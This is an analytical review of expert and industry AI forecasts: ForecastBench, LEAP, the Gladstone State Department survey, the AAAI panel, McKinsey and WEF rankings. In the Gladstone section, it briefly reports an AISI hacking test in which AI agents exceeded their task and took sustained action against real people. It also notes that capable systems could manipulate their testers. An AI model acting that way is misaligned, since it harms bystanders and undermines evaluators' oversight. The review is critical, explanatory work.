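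Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to that word. The post mentioned a debate about what the milestone would mean, but left out the full report's summary of the reasons. Superforecasters had pointed out in their written explanations that many questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where AI systems benefit from easy access to past figures. They also noted that with new systems entering every two weeks, one might eventually pass the mark by luck. Many of those who gave an early date thought an AI win would prove little.

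Good Judgment's point is sound, though it sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the argument. Superforecasters were the most bullish about the date of this milestone, but that does not mean they were the most bullish about AI's judgment. Readers needed the written explanations to distinguish between these views.

All three dates now look late. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend in test scores and projected in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. By July 2026, slightly sooner than projected, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Matching superforecasters falls slightly short of beating them, so the exact milestone in the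 Wave 5 question may still be unmet.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) replied that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working mostly alone. It added that superforecasters do better when they discuss and update their forecasts in teams. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human results age, and it planned a new round for fall 2026.

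Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts because its professionals and AI bots compete in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

A different limit may matter more for LEAP. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (2026) considers it an open question how well AI systems handle conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will follow if something else happens. Many of LEAP's most useful questions are conditional, such as those about catastrophes under slow and rapid progress.

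### Economists on growth and jobs

The study of AI's economic effects by Karger and colleagues, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March 2026, compares academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public.

The groups agreed surprisingly closely. The median respondent in every group expected annual GDP growth of 2.5%, compared with usual medium-run forecasts of about 2.0%. Yet the average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61%. Even moderate progress would mean AI could do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days.

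Economists cite slow adoption, an aging population and the record of earlier technologies to explain why they expect ordinary growth despite large technical advances. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, and respondents could assume that regulation or habit would delay its use.

Economists expected that if progress is rapid, growth would be 3.5% and the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Across the expert groups, Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. They note that US growth was comparable after the Second World War, as was labor force participation before women entered paid work in large numbers.

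These forecasts fall between two extremes in the economic literature. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. In other models, growth keeps accelerating once AI automates research as well as production.

Economists and the public made similar forecasts but differed on policy. Among economists, 72% supported retraining workers, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. The public supported all three. The difference probably reflects the groups' values, or their beliefs about what such programs achieve, more than their expectations for AI.

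### Company leaders and safety leaders

In statements collected by Murphy and colleagues, the heads of AI companies give much earlier dates than any group on the panel. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "maybe in the next five to 10 years".

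Part of the gap comes from definitions. LEAP counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, costs at most five times as much as human labor and convinces most of the panel, and none of the three leaders attached such conditions. These conditions might add a few years, but the gap is much larger. Hassabis's range ends in 2035, while LEAP's experts give AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, so most of the gap must be a real difference of opinion.

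Company leaders see unreleased models, but they also gain from promising fast progress. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026 the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while experts expected slower progress than occurred. LEAP's industry members do not agree with company leaders' dates, but only 20 of the 76 worked at one of five leading companies, so the panel is weak evidence of what people inside those companies believe.

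AI safety leaders are another group whose views people often compare with the surveys. In February 2026, participants in the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of prominent figures in AI safety and catastrophic risk, answered a survey, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. They belong to this group because they are concerned about AI, and those willing to publish may differ from the rest. Their answers can show what leading figures in AI safety think, but not what AI researchers in general think.

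The safety leaders and ESPAI's 2023 respondents are different people who answered at different times. The date matters because ESPAI's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by 13 years in 14 months. LEAP's Wave 8 experts, who answered within about three months of the safety leaders, are a better comparison. LEAP could also compare its members who have ties to effective altruism with the rest of the panel, which would hold the date and the wording constant.

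### Opinion, definition and date

The headline forecasts differ in almost every respect that could affect a date:

| Who | When asked | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents | October 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | About 40% by 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | About 40% by 2047 |
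| Sam Altman | January 2025 | AGI, undefined | Probably by January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis | August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Perhaps 2030 to 2035 |

Only the two LEAP groups answered the same question at the same time, and their forecasts are three years apart.

The first two rows are harder to reconcile. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work, which HLMI includes, and LEAP's experts answered two and a half years after ESPAI's, following a period of fast progress. Both differences should make LEAP's date earlier, but its experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2057, ten years later than ESPAI's date for HLMI.

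LEAP's other requirements, especially the majority vote, might explain some of this. So might its two-step question, which prompts people to consider that AGI may never come, and its use of medians, where ESPAI averages whole curves. The panels also differ. More than half of LEAP's experts are economists or policy specialists, though their forecasts resemble the computer scientists'. The institute could test how much the question matters by giving ESPAI's wording to a random half of its panel.

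## The 2023 Gladstone AI survey for the US State Department

In 2022, the US State Department paid a small team to read the literature, talk to insiders and report on where AI is heading. *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023) is the resulting landscape review and, despite its title, contains no poll.

TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* describes how the work came about. In October 2022, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear threats, asked for bids for a report that could help it decide whether to monitor AI as well. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that gave officials technical briefings on AI, won the $250,000 contract.

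The bureau's interest in weapons shaped the survey. Risks take up 26 of the 43 pages of the main text, and Gladstone often compares AI with weapons of mass destruction (WMD). In February 2024 Gladstone followed the survey with an action plan, *Defense in Depth*, which proposes controls on AI development.

### Where the evidence came from

The survey's bibliography has 180 entries, including peer-reviewed papers, technical reports from AI companies, news articles and blog posts. Harris and colleagues justify this mix by saying that private labs lead the field and often publish without peer review. They say they read each source closely and checked that it supports the claim it is cited for.

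The survey also draws on conversations with unnamed people. Researchers at large technology companies told the authors that worries about public opinion influence which models their employers release. Staff at leading labs said that hedge funds were trying to recruit technical staff with salaries well into the millions of dollars. The survey does not give the number of people consulted, how the authors chose them or what they asked. It has no sampling frame (a list of the people who could have been chosen), no questionnaire and no elicited probabilities.

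Harris and colleagues report interviewing more than 200 people over thirteen months for the action plan, drawn from three governments, cloud companies, safety organizations and the leading labs. These people were not a sample of any defined group. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* says the interviews were about what risks kept people up at night. If the interviewers asked roughly that question, they invited worries and gave calmer people little to say.

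Readers can check the survey's claims against its citations, and some claims are weaker than they sound. The survey says that, by some estimates, AGI may arrive "with high probability by the end of the decade", and cites two magazine articles. One reports the views of Google DeepMind's chief executive, and the other is about disagreement over what AGI means. The survey also describes a consensus among the three leading labs that current training methods carry significant risks, but it cites two documents from OpenAI and Anthropic and none from Google DeepMind.

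The survey also describes DeepMind's 2022 model Gato inconsistently. The main text says Gato outperformed more than half of human experts on 450 tasks, while an annex says it did those tasks at least half as well as an expert. The annex's claim is much less impressive and matches what DeepMind measured.

### The argument for scaling

The technical argument starts with the computing power used to train leading models, which developers were increasing more than fourfold each year. At exactly fourfold a year, training would use 64 times as much computing power after three years and about 1,000 times as much after five.

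Gladstone AI then argued that larger models trained with more data and computing power had consistently been more capable. Researchers had described this relationship in "scaling laws" since 2020, and in some cases it had held as the inputs grew more than ten-million-fold. Gladstone's main example was the progress from GPT-3, which could write humanlike tweets, to GPT-4, which scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam.

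Most advanced AI systems in 2023 were transformers, a type of neural network whose attention mechanism picks out the parts of a text that matter most for predicting the next word. Transformers run efficiently on modern chips, so developers can keep enlarging them. Gladstone AI therefore concluded that scaling was "the most prominent path" to more powerful AI, and that AGI might need few or no further conceptual breakthroughs.

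The scaling laws alone do not establish that conclusion. They mainly describe how accurately a model predicts text, and Gladstone AI stresses that nobody can tell in advance which abilities will appear at the next scale. The trend therefore supports a general expectation of more capable AI, but not a date for any particular ability. Gladstone AI relies heavily on the opinions of people at the labs for those dates.

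They also name four limits of transformers:

- Capacity: large models need a great deal of memory and can process only a limited length of text at once.
- Veracity: a model trained to produce probable text will sometimes produce plausible falsehoods.
- Reliability: a model may be far more confident than its accuracy justifies, or give very different answers after a trivial change in wording.
- Latency: attention takes time, and doubling the length of the text quadruples the work.

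The Gladstone AI survey cites progress in memory, information retrieval and speed, but names no remedy for poor reliability. It leaves open whether these advances, together with more scaling, would take transformers well beyond human experts on every task.

The survey describes other approaches that could replace or supplement transformers if transformers fall short. One is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, sometimes by playing against copies of itself. Another is a recurrent design, which reads a sequence piece by piece and carries a memory forward. The survey does not rank these alternatives or estimate how likely each is to succeed. It predicts that any successful approach will need huge amounts of computing power and data. Most of its policy argument would therefore hold even if transformers fell short, because controls on computing power would still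 apply.

### How the authors rank the risks

The survey covers six categories of risk: weaponization, attacks on AI systems themselves, unpredictable acceleration of science, accidents, loss of human agency as people hand over decisions, and alignment failure, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Harris and colleagues focus on weaponization and alignment failure, but acknowledge that experts disagree about which categories deserve the most attention.

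They argue that both problems already exist on a small scale, and that current training methods will probably lead to worse alignment failures. They also argue that work on these two risks would reduce the others, and that rival countries share an interest in preventing alignment failure, whereas fear of weaponization encourages an arms race. These last two reasons concern what makes a useful policy priority, so the ranking is not an estimate of which risks are most likely or most harmful.

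The authors then describe, without ranking them, four ways in which dangerous models could arise or spread: development inside closed labs, public release of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), theft, and sale. They worry about public release because it is irreversible and because users can cheaply remove a model's safety training. They estimated that open models might be as little as nine months behind closed ones, based on the computing power used to train one pair of models. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute compared hacking ability instead and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates measure things too different to show a trend, but both support the authors' view that a closed lab's lead is short.

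The survey found no technique that could reliably keep increasingly capable systems under human control, and no agreement on how hard it would be to find one. OpenAI was releasing models gradually and planned to use AI to help align later systems. Google DeepMind put more emphasis on understanding what happens inside a model. Anthropic had separate plans for whether alignment proved easy, hard or impossible.

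The survey's clearest ranking concerns the stages of a model's life:

| Stage | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Lowest | Few people have access, though theft is possible |
| Evaluation and internal use | Moderate | More people have access, and a capable system could manipulate its testers |
| Standard deployment | High | The public can look for ways around the safeguards |
| Continuous deployment | Very high | The system keeps a memory and can carry out long plans |
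| Continuous learning | Highest | The system also changes itself as it operates |

The order is based on reasoning about how much access and freedom each stage allows, not on accident data. Events in 2026 suggest that "moderate" is too low for some evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an AISI hacking test in which AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people, one of several such incidents across the sector. The agents did not need to persuade a tester to give them internet access, because AISI had already provided it to match the tools of a real attacker. An agent doing a long task with such tools is also close to what the survey calls continuous deployment, so one test can belong to two of the stages.

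### The dated forecasts

The survey's forecasts run from November 3, 2023, when Gladstone submitted it. The shortest have now expired:

| Forecast | Window ends | Evidence by December 2026 | Can it be resolved as worded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at leading labs consider AGI plausible within five years | November 2028 | Window still open | No |
| AI will "plausibly" create WMD-level risks within four years | November 2027 | Window still open | No |
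| Lab researchers fear systems capable of catastrophic malware attacks within 12 to 36 months | November 2026 | Large rise in hacking ability | Only in part |
| The same researchers fear systems that assist in bioweapon design | November 2026 | Better biology answers, but difficulty with a complete design task | No |
| They also fear systems that direct swarms of humanlike autonomous agents | November 2026 | Sustained unintended action by agents during tests | No |
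| At least some of these three abilities are "very likely" within three years | November 2026 | Supported by the evidence on hacking | Only on a loose reading |

The AGI forecast reports other people's opinions, so it would be accurate if lab leaders really held that view in 2023, whatever happens by 2028. The survey also defines AGI in three ways. In the summary, AI must match or exceed people at all economically useful tasks. In the main text, it must be superior in "all, or nearly all" economic and strategic domains, and in the glossary, only in "a broad range" of them. A system could therefore meet the glossary's definition years before the summary's.

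The evidence is strongest for hacking. On December 1, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. The announcement came four weeks after the forecast window closed, which hardly matters for a forecast this loose. But passing a test is not the same as carrying out a catastrophic attack, and the survey sets no threshold for "catastrophic". The action plan defines catastrophic risks circularly, as risks of catastrophic events up to and including human extinction.

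EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that AISI found stronger performance on biology questions, but that the models it tested still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish. MI5's director general warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. This doesn't settle the forecast, because "assisting" could mean anything from explaining a textbook to solving the hardest step.

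The forecast about swarms has a similar problem. In AISI's incident, agents pursued goals over a sustained period, but the incident did not test whether one system can direct a swarm. Nobody has said how humanlike the agents must be, either.

If the three abilities are defined loosely, the survey's evidence suggests that all of them already existed in 2023. It lists autonomous hacking agents and the re-engineering of biochemical compounds by untrained users among the things AI could already support. It also describes GPT-4 splitting up a complex task and passing the parts to copies of itself. The forecasts predict something new only if they require more advanced abilities than these, and the survey never specifies how much more advanced.

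The phrase "at least some" makes the three-year forecast even easier to fulfill. If each of the three abilities had an independent 50% chance of appearing, the chance of at least one appearing would be 87.5%. The forecast was right about the direction of change, especially in hacking, but it is too vague to deserve much credit for accuracy.

A forecast that Gladstone AI quoted from a leaked Anthropic document has fared worse. The document predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", but AISI's figures show open models getting closer to the leading ones in hacking ability during that period.

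### Criticism and replies

Critics mostly discussed the action plan, but some of their objections also apply to the survey. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, largely agreed with Gladstone about the dangers but thought the plan would not persuade an informed skeptic. The plan quoted three alarming statements from roughly 200 conversations about labs' lack of precautions, and a skeptic could assume that they came from the three most worried people. Mowshowitz called this "anecdata" and asked for statistics, such as the percentage of lab staff who thought their employer was unprepared.

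The plan includes a few probabilities. Gladstone asked for estimates of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in 2024, and the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Mowshowitz found the question strange because it counted "global and irreversible" effects, which might include swinging an election, so the estimates are open to different readings.

The most disputed proposal was a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model. The plan's figures would have put GPT-4 in the category of models too dangerous to develop, although OpenAI had already released it. In a comment under Mowshowitz's article, someone involved with the report replied that every threshold was only an example, since any fixed number would soon be outdated. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but warned that readers would treat the examples as proposals unless each one had a disclaimer.

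Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt such a limit without some outside shock. He also asked whether a ban on releasing powerful open models would just drive developers to Europe. Edouard Harris replied that Gladstone had spent a long time looking for alternatives, but that nobody can take back a model once it is public.

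David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw both "a lot of hype" and real threats, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). In the survey, Harris and colleagues answer the charge of hype by pointing out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers credited with founding deep learning, had become worried without any financial reason to exaggerate, and that lab executives who warn of disaster risk strict limits on their own business. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that the warnings are marketing, but it doesn't address selection, which can tilt the views of lab staff just as it can those of AI researchers in general.

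Gladstone sold briefings to officials, and its plan recommended heavy spending on teaching officials about AI. It therefore had an interest in that recommendation, though this doesn't make the advice wrong.

### Reviews and polls

AI Impacts closed its 2023 poll ten days before Gladstone submitted the survey. The poll's combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Someone who shared that forecast could call AGI "plausible" within five years and still expect it to take decades. Gladstone's survey shows only that some well-placed people took an early date seriously, while the poll measured how likely researchers thought one was and how widely they disagreed.

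An annex to the report lists five objections from Yann LeCun, the third founder of deep learning and then Meta's head of AI, and rebuts each one. It explains why the authors think LeCun is wrong, but not how many researchers agree with him. A poll would count skeptics' answers the same as anyone else's, though it might not record their arguments.

A review can turn up things that no questionnaire would have covered, such as the hedge funds' recruiting. It can also show which conclusions depend on which facts. If the growth of computing power slowed sharply, a reader of Gladstone's survey would know which part of the argument to revise, but a reader given only the date of 2047 would not know how to change it. AI Impacts, however, can put the same questions to a new sample and measure the change. If another team repeated Gladstone's work, it would choose other sources and talk to other people,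 so nobody could tell how much of the difference was due to changes in AI rather than the change of authors.

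## Which technical paths experts and industry rank highest

In 2023, based on documents and conversations, Gladstone called scaling the most prominent path to advanced AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, later asked researchers a similar question, and about three quarters of those who answered doubted that scaling would lead to AGI.

### The AAAI survey

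Francesca Rossi, AAAI's president at the time, recruited 24 experienced researchers to review 17 topics in AI research. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and AAAI (2025) published the result in March as *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. The panel also surveyed AAAI's wider community, and 475 people responded. About two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. A fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

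In its best-known result, the panel reported that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. It also reported that 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

Journalists soon narrowed the claim. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* described it as doubt about adding computing power and data to current models. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presented it as doubt about language models. The panel's phrase covers every method in use at the time, including robots that learn by trial and error.

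TechSpot also presented the 76% as a share of all 475 people. The real base is probably much smaller, because respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, but only 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body). The sizes of some other groups can be inferred from the exact percentages. On AI agents, the panel reports figures such as 68.86%, 54.49% and 29.34%, which match 115, 91 and 49 people out of 167. The figures on ethics and safety match a group of 160. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, the 76% represents about 120 people.

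Self-selection is a bigger problem than the small number of respondents. The panel warns about it in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. People who choose to answer questions about AGI may well have stronger views on it than those who skip them. Where respondents work also matters. Companies train the largest models, so most respondents probably had no direct experience of working at that scale. Academics have a professional interest in methods that don't need a giant data center, and company researchers have one in scaling.

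### What counts as a current approach

By early 2025, developers were improving AI in at least four ways:

- Pretraining: a model learns by predicting text from a vast collection. Developers scale this up with larger models, more data and more computing power.
- Reinforcement learning: the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.
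- Computation at answer time: the model reasons at greater length, or tries several solutions, before it answers.
- Agent software: a program around the model lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps.

Progress since then has come from all four methods together. The steep rise in METR's time horizons does not show how much each method contributed, so it is not evidence of who was right about scaling.

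If "scaling" means little more than additional pretraining, developers' choices support the doubters. Developers did not rely on larger pretraining runs alone, and they would have had less reason to develop the other methods if such runs had been enough.

On a broad reading, "current approaches" includes everything developers were already doing. The panel's report discusses reasoning models, citing DeepSeek-R1, and agents built on language models, so both were current when it came out. The panel also interpreted the answer broadly, as doubt about whether "current machine learning paradigms" are sufficient. On this reading, the doubt looks less justified than it did in 2025, because more of the same four ingredients has taken AI from completing software tasks of under an hour to solving hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

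The broad reading fits the wording better, but even on that reading the doubters may be right about AGI. If AGI includes physical work, AI still has a long way to go, since METR estimates a two-minute horizon for making coffee. The Decoder's account of the report also lists gaps in long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events, and causal reasoning.

Researchers could disagree about how those gaps close. If a developer reached AGI in 2028 by attaching a new kind of memory to a much larger model, one researcher could call the memory the missing breakthrough, and another could call it a small addition to a scaled-up model. Both could cite the AAAI result as support.

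The question, as the panel reports it, also has no deadline, so the doubters cannot be proved wrong until AGI arrives. AAAI could get a checkable forecast by asking how likely it is that a system built only with methods published before 2025 will meet a stated definition of AGI by 2030. Someone would still have to decide whether an improved version of an old method counts as a new one.

### What AAAI's respondents favored

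The panel's other technical questions show where respondents wanted research to go:

| Research direction | Share in favor |
|---|---|
| New neural network architectures, to make AI more trustworthy | 77% |
| Combining learning with reasoning methods | 77% |
| Embodiment, as important for the future of AI research | 75% |
| New neural network architectures, to make AI more factual | 73% |
| External fact-checking tools | 70% |
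| Models that describe their own reasoning | 70% |
| Simple, understandable models in place of neural networks | 61% |
| Artificial evolution, as a route to embodied AI | 35% |
| Human-like personalities, to make AI more trustworthy | 24% |

These figures measure approval, and respondents could support one direction without giving up another. Each topic also had its own volunteers and its own scale. For reasoning, "in favor" means a score of 6 or 7 out of 7, while for embodiment it means agreeing with a statement. The order of the items near the top therefore means little. The low scores are more informative, because respondents withheld approval even though they didn't have to choose between directions.

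Respondents' support for new architectures and their view of symbolic AI both fit their doubts about scaling. Symbolic AI programs apply explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. About 62% of respondents thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what is needed to reach human-level reasoning, and 25% put the share at three quarters or more. But nobody has defined a unit for measuring such a share. For example, if a language model writes a proof and a logic program checks it, the combined system could be 5% symbolic by lines of code but 50% symbolic by importance.

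Only 24% of respondents said that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and 37% said that its results must be guaranteed correct. The panel concluded that the field should do more to communicate the successes of formal methods. This was the panel's own view, since most respondents did not treat formal guarantees as essential.

In safety questions with the same format, 74% chose education as a way to make AI safer, 72% chose technical research and 61% chose regulation. In a group of 160, the gap between education and technical research is four people. The categories are also too broad for a funder to use in choosing which research problem to support.

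Among respondents on agents, 59% named the difficulty of interpreting language models as a challenge and 51% named security risks. On evaluation, 75% agreed that a lack of rigor is holding back AI research, and 40% chose a lack of suitable methods as the biggest obstacle, ahead of the opacity of the systems (26%) and the cost of testing (18%). These respondents had to pick one obstacle, so their answers form one of the few real rankings in the survey.

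### What could enable or block AGI

A forecaster can doubt that current methods will lead to AGI and still expect AGI. In LEAP's Wave 8, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A forecaster could reach that 80% by assigning 15 percentage points to scaled-up versions of today's methods and 65 to methods that nobody has invented yet. That forecaster would match LEAP's median and also agree with the majority in AAAI's survey who doubt current methods.

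The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to asking for such a split when it asked the Wave 8 panelists which factors would enable AGI by 2040 and which would block it. Its summary of the wave reports the dates but not the answers about factors. The dates imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the typical expert must expect some obstacle to remain until then.

That obstacle is probably not difficulty with hard technical problems. In LEAP's early waves, according to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The panel thus considered this about three times as likely as AGI over roughly the same period. The main difference is that LEAP's definition of AGI requires breadth and low cost, so an expert who expects brilliant but uneven systems would give both answers.

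The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, reviewed the literature and held a workshop. It identified eight limitations of current AI that stand in the way of automating most cognitive work, and described the evidence that would show progress on each. The interviews don't measure how many researchers agree with the list, but readers can check each limitation as new systems appear, which AAAI's single question does not allow.

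In the United States, a task force of the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which represents computing researchers, also relied on discussions, holding roundtables at AAAI's 2025 conference and afterward. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) presents the ideas as the authors' own, shaped by those roundtables.

In its ESPAI questionnaire, AI Impacts asks some respondents to estimate how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if there had been only half as much of one input, such as researchers' effort, work on training data or improvement in algorithms. For researchers' effort, someone who thinks progress is proportional to the number of researchers would answer 50%, while someone who thinks extra researchers mostly duplicate each other's work might answer 20%.

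This gives each input its own number, but the numbers are hard to rank because "half" means different things. For researchers, it means half as many people. For computing, the 2016 questionnaire used a logarithmic scale. It told respondents that hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years and asked them to imagine a fall by a factor of five instead, so the same money would buy only a quarter as much computing at the end of the decade. Respondents could therefore estimate a bigger loss for computing because they were asked to imagine a bigger cut. The inputs also depend on each other, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on computers.

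### McKinsey's technology trends

Companies and investors also publish rankings, most of them about business. The consulting firm McKinsey ranks technology trends every year for executives. Its *McKinsey Technology Trends Outlook* (Yee, Chui and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 trends. For each trend, the team searched for keywords in six kinds of data: search engine queries, news articles, patents, research publications, equity investment and job postings. It then scaled each count from 0 to 1 relative to the other trends. Patents and research publications make up an innovation score, and news and searches make up an interest score. McKinsey also used its own expert interviews to score adoption from 1 (largely unproven in business) to 5 (in full use across the organization).

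None of these scores estimates how much a technology will eventually matter. The interest score rises with publicity, and Yee and colleagues acknowledge that people can inflate it deliberately. Hype can also raise the innovation score by leading researchers to publish more about a fashionable technology. Of the AAAI respondents who answered the questions on public perception, 74% said hype was driving the direction of AI research.

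The ranking also depends on how McKinsey groups technologies into trends. In 2025 it merged applied AI, generative AI, industrialized machine learning and next-generation software development into a single AI trend. Suppose four trends have 20, 15, 10 and 5 mentions, with no overlap, and a fifth has 30. The fifth ranks first until the other four are merged into one trend with 50 mentions.

Yee and colleagues counted money that companies raise from investors or receive in acquisitions, but excluded companies' own capital spending. This exclusion matters especially for AI because it leaves out the data centers that large technology firms pay for themselves, which are among the biggest costs of AI. By McKinsey's measure, energy and mobility attracted the most equity investment in 2024, ahead of AI. Agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own) had fairly low investment but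 was among the fastest-growing trends.

The 2026 edition shows the same difference between ranking by size and ranking by growth. In *McKinsey Technology Trends Outlook 2026*, Chui, Roberts and Catlin (2026) write that the year's technology story has moved "off the screen and into the physical world". They report that energy technologies drew nearly $200 billion in 2025, partly because AI needs power. But *McKinsey выявила пять трендов, где возможен кратный рост инвестиций в 2026 году* (2026), from the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, lists five trends in which investment could multiply during 2026, with AI first, followed by robotics and software development. The rankings can differ because a field that grows from $5 billion to $15 billion ranks high by growth but is still small.

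*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), McKinsey's survey of companies' use of AI, found that 40% of respondents from organizations with annual revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%. This supports the 2025 judgment that agents were on the rise, at least in large firms. But the survey and that judgment both come from McKinsey, and Michael Chui is an author of all three reports. McKinsey sells advice on adopting new technology, so it benefits when executives believe they need to act.

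### The World Economic Forum's ten technologies

The World Economic Forum publishes an annual list of ten emerging technologies with Frontiers, a scientific publisher. Nominations used to come from a survey of the forum's expert network, Frontiers' chief editors and the list's steering committee, according to the World Economic Forum's *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2025* (2025). Language models replaced the survey for 2026.

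The appendix to the World Economic Forum's *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2026* (2026) describes the new procedure. Frontiers asked three AI models, two from OpenAI and one from Google, for up to ten technologies in each of 21 areas (eight academic fields and 13 industries). One pass would yield at most 630 nominations (21 × 10 × 3), but the starting list had more than 1,200, so Frontiers must have run the process more than once or added technologies from elsewhere. Its software then scored each technology by how often related concepts appeared in academic articles over ten years.

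Staff and experts at the forum helped cut the list to about 80, and outside researchers cut it to 20. Each of the 20 received an impact score for the number of large social problems it might help with, and a score for business traction:

traction = 0.45 × funding + 0.30 × number of active companies + 0.25 × recent acceleration

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 100. An established technology with scores of 90, 70 and 20 gets 66.5, while a newcomer with 30, 20 and 100 gets 44.5, even though it is growing much faster. The formula gives a lot of credit to technologies that are already established, although the list is meant to cover emerging ones.

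An advisory council made the final choice in February 2026. Its members submitted anonymous assessments, then discussed and revised them over two 90-minute meetings. These experts chose mostly from options that language models had proposed. Models trained on existing text and a score based on published articles will tend to favor subjects that people already write about.

The winners include electric vehicles that feed power back to the grid, faster lithium extraction, and cancer vaccines made from a patient's own tumor. Frontiers' announcement, published by ALPSP as *Tech race moves from AI to factories, hospitals and power grids* (2026), presents the list as a sign that the technologies with the greatest impact are moving from screens into the physical world. That is hard to conclude from the list, because the forum removed innovations that had appeared in earlier editions. Generative AI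 was on the 2023 list, so it could not have returned however important it had become. Frontiers also has a commercial stake in the list, which showcases its data and software.

### The State of AI Report

*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an annual review of research, industry and politics, puts four themes at the top: AI that builds AI, physical AI, a boom in inference (the running of trained models) and growing cyber risks. Nathan Benaich selects the material and debates the evidence with researchers and people who build AI products. There is no scoring formula, so readers can't trace why a theme made the list. Benaich has also invested in AI companies since 2013, and an investor is likely to know the most about the fields in which they hold shares, and to gain when others become interested in those fields. Benaich states this interest openly and grades the report's predictions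 every year.

The 2025 edition added a survey of about 1,200 AI practitioners, 95% of whom said they used AI at work or at home. That figure is of little use for ranking technical paths because it measures the use of existing products, and people who work with AI are the most likely to use it.

### Where the rankings agree

| Ranking | Who chooses | What counts | Stake in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
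| AAAI survey | Volunteers from AAAI's community | Opinions about research | Mostly academics, with methods of their own to defend |
| McKinsey trends | McKinsey's authors and the experts they interview | Publicity, patents, publications, investment, hiring and adoption | Sells advice on new technology |
| World Economic Forum list | Language models nominate, and experts decide | Novelty, publications, social benefit and funding | Frontiers promotes its data and software |
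| State of AI Report | Benaich | Editorial judgment | Invests in AI companies |

All four emphasize the physical world, but in different senses. AAAI asked its respondents whether AI research needs machines with bodies. McKinsey means power grids, chips, robots and satellites. Much of the forum's list is energy, medicine and materials, some of which would matter just as much without AI. Only the AAAI result bears directly on how to build more capable AI, and robots are the only item on McKinsey's list that overlaps with it.

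The rankings are not independent, because an increase in investment can raise a technology in several of them. When investors put money into a field, companies advertise jobs, journalists write about it and more people search for it. McKinsey counts all of these, while the forum counts the funding and the companies.

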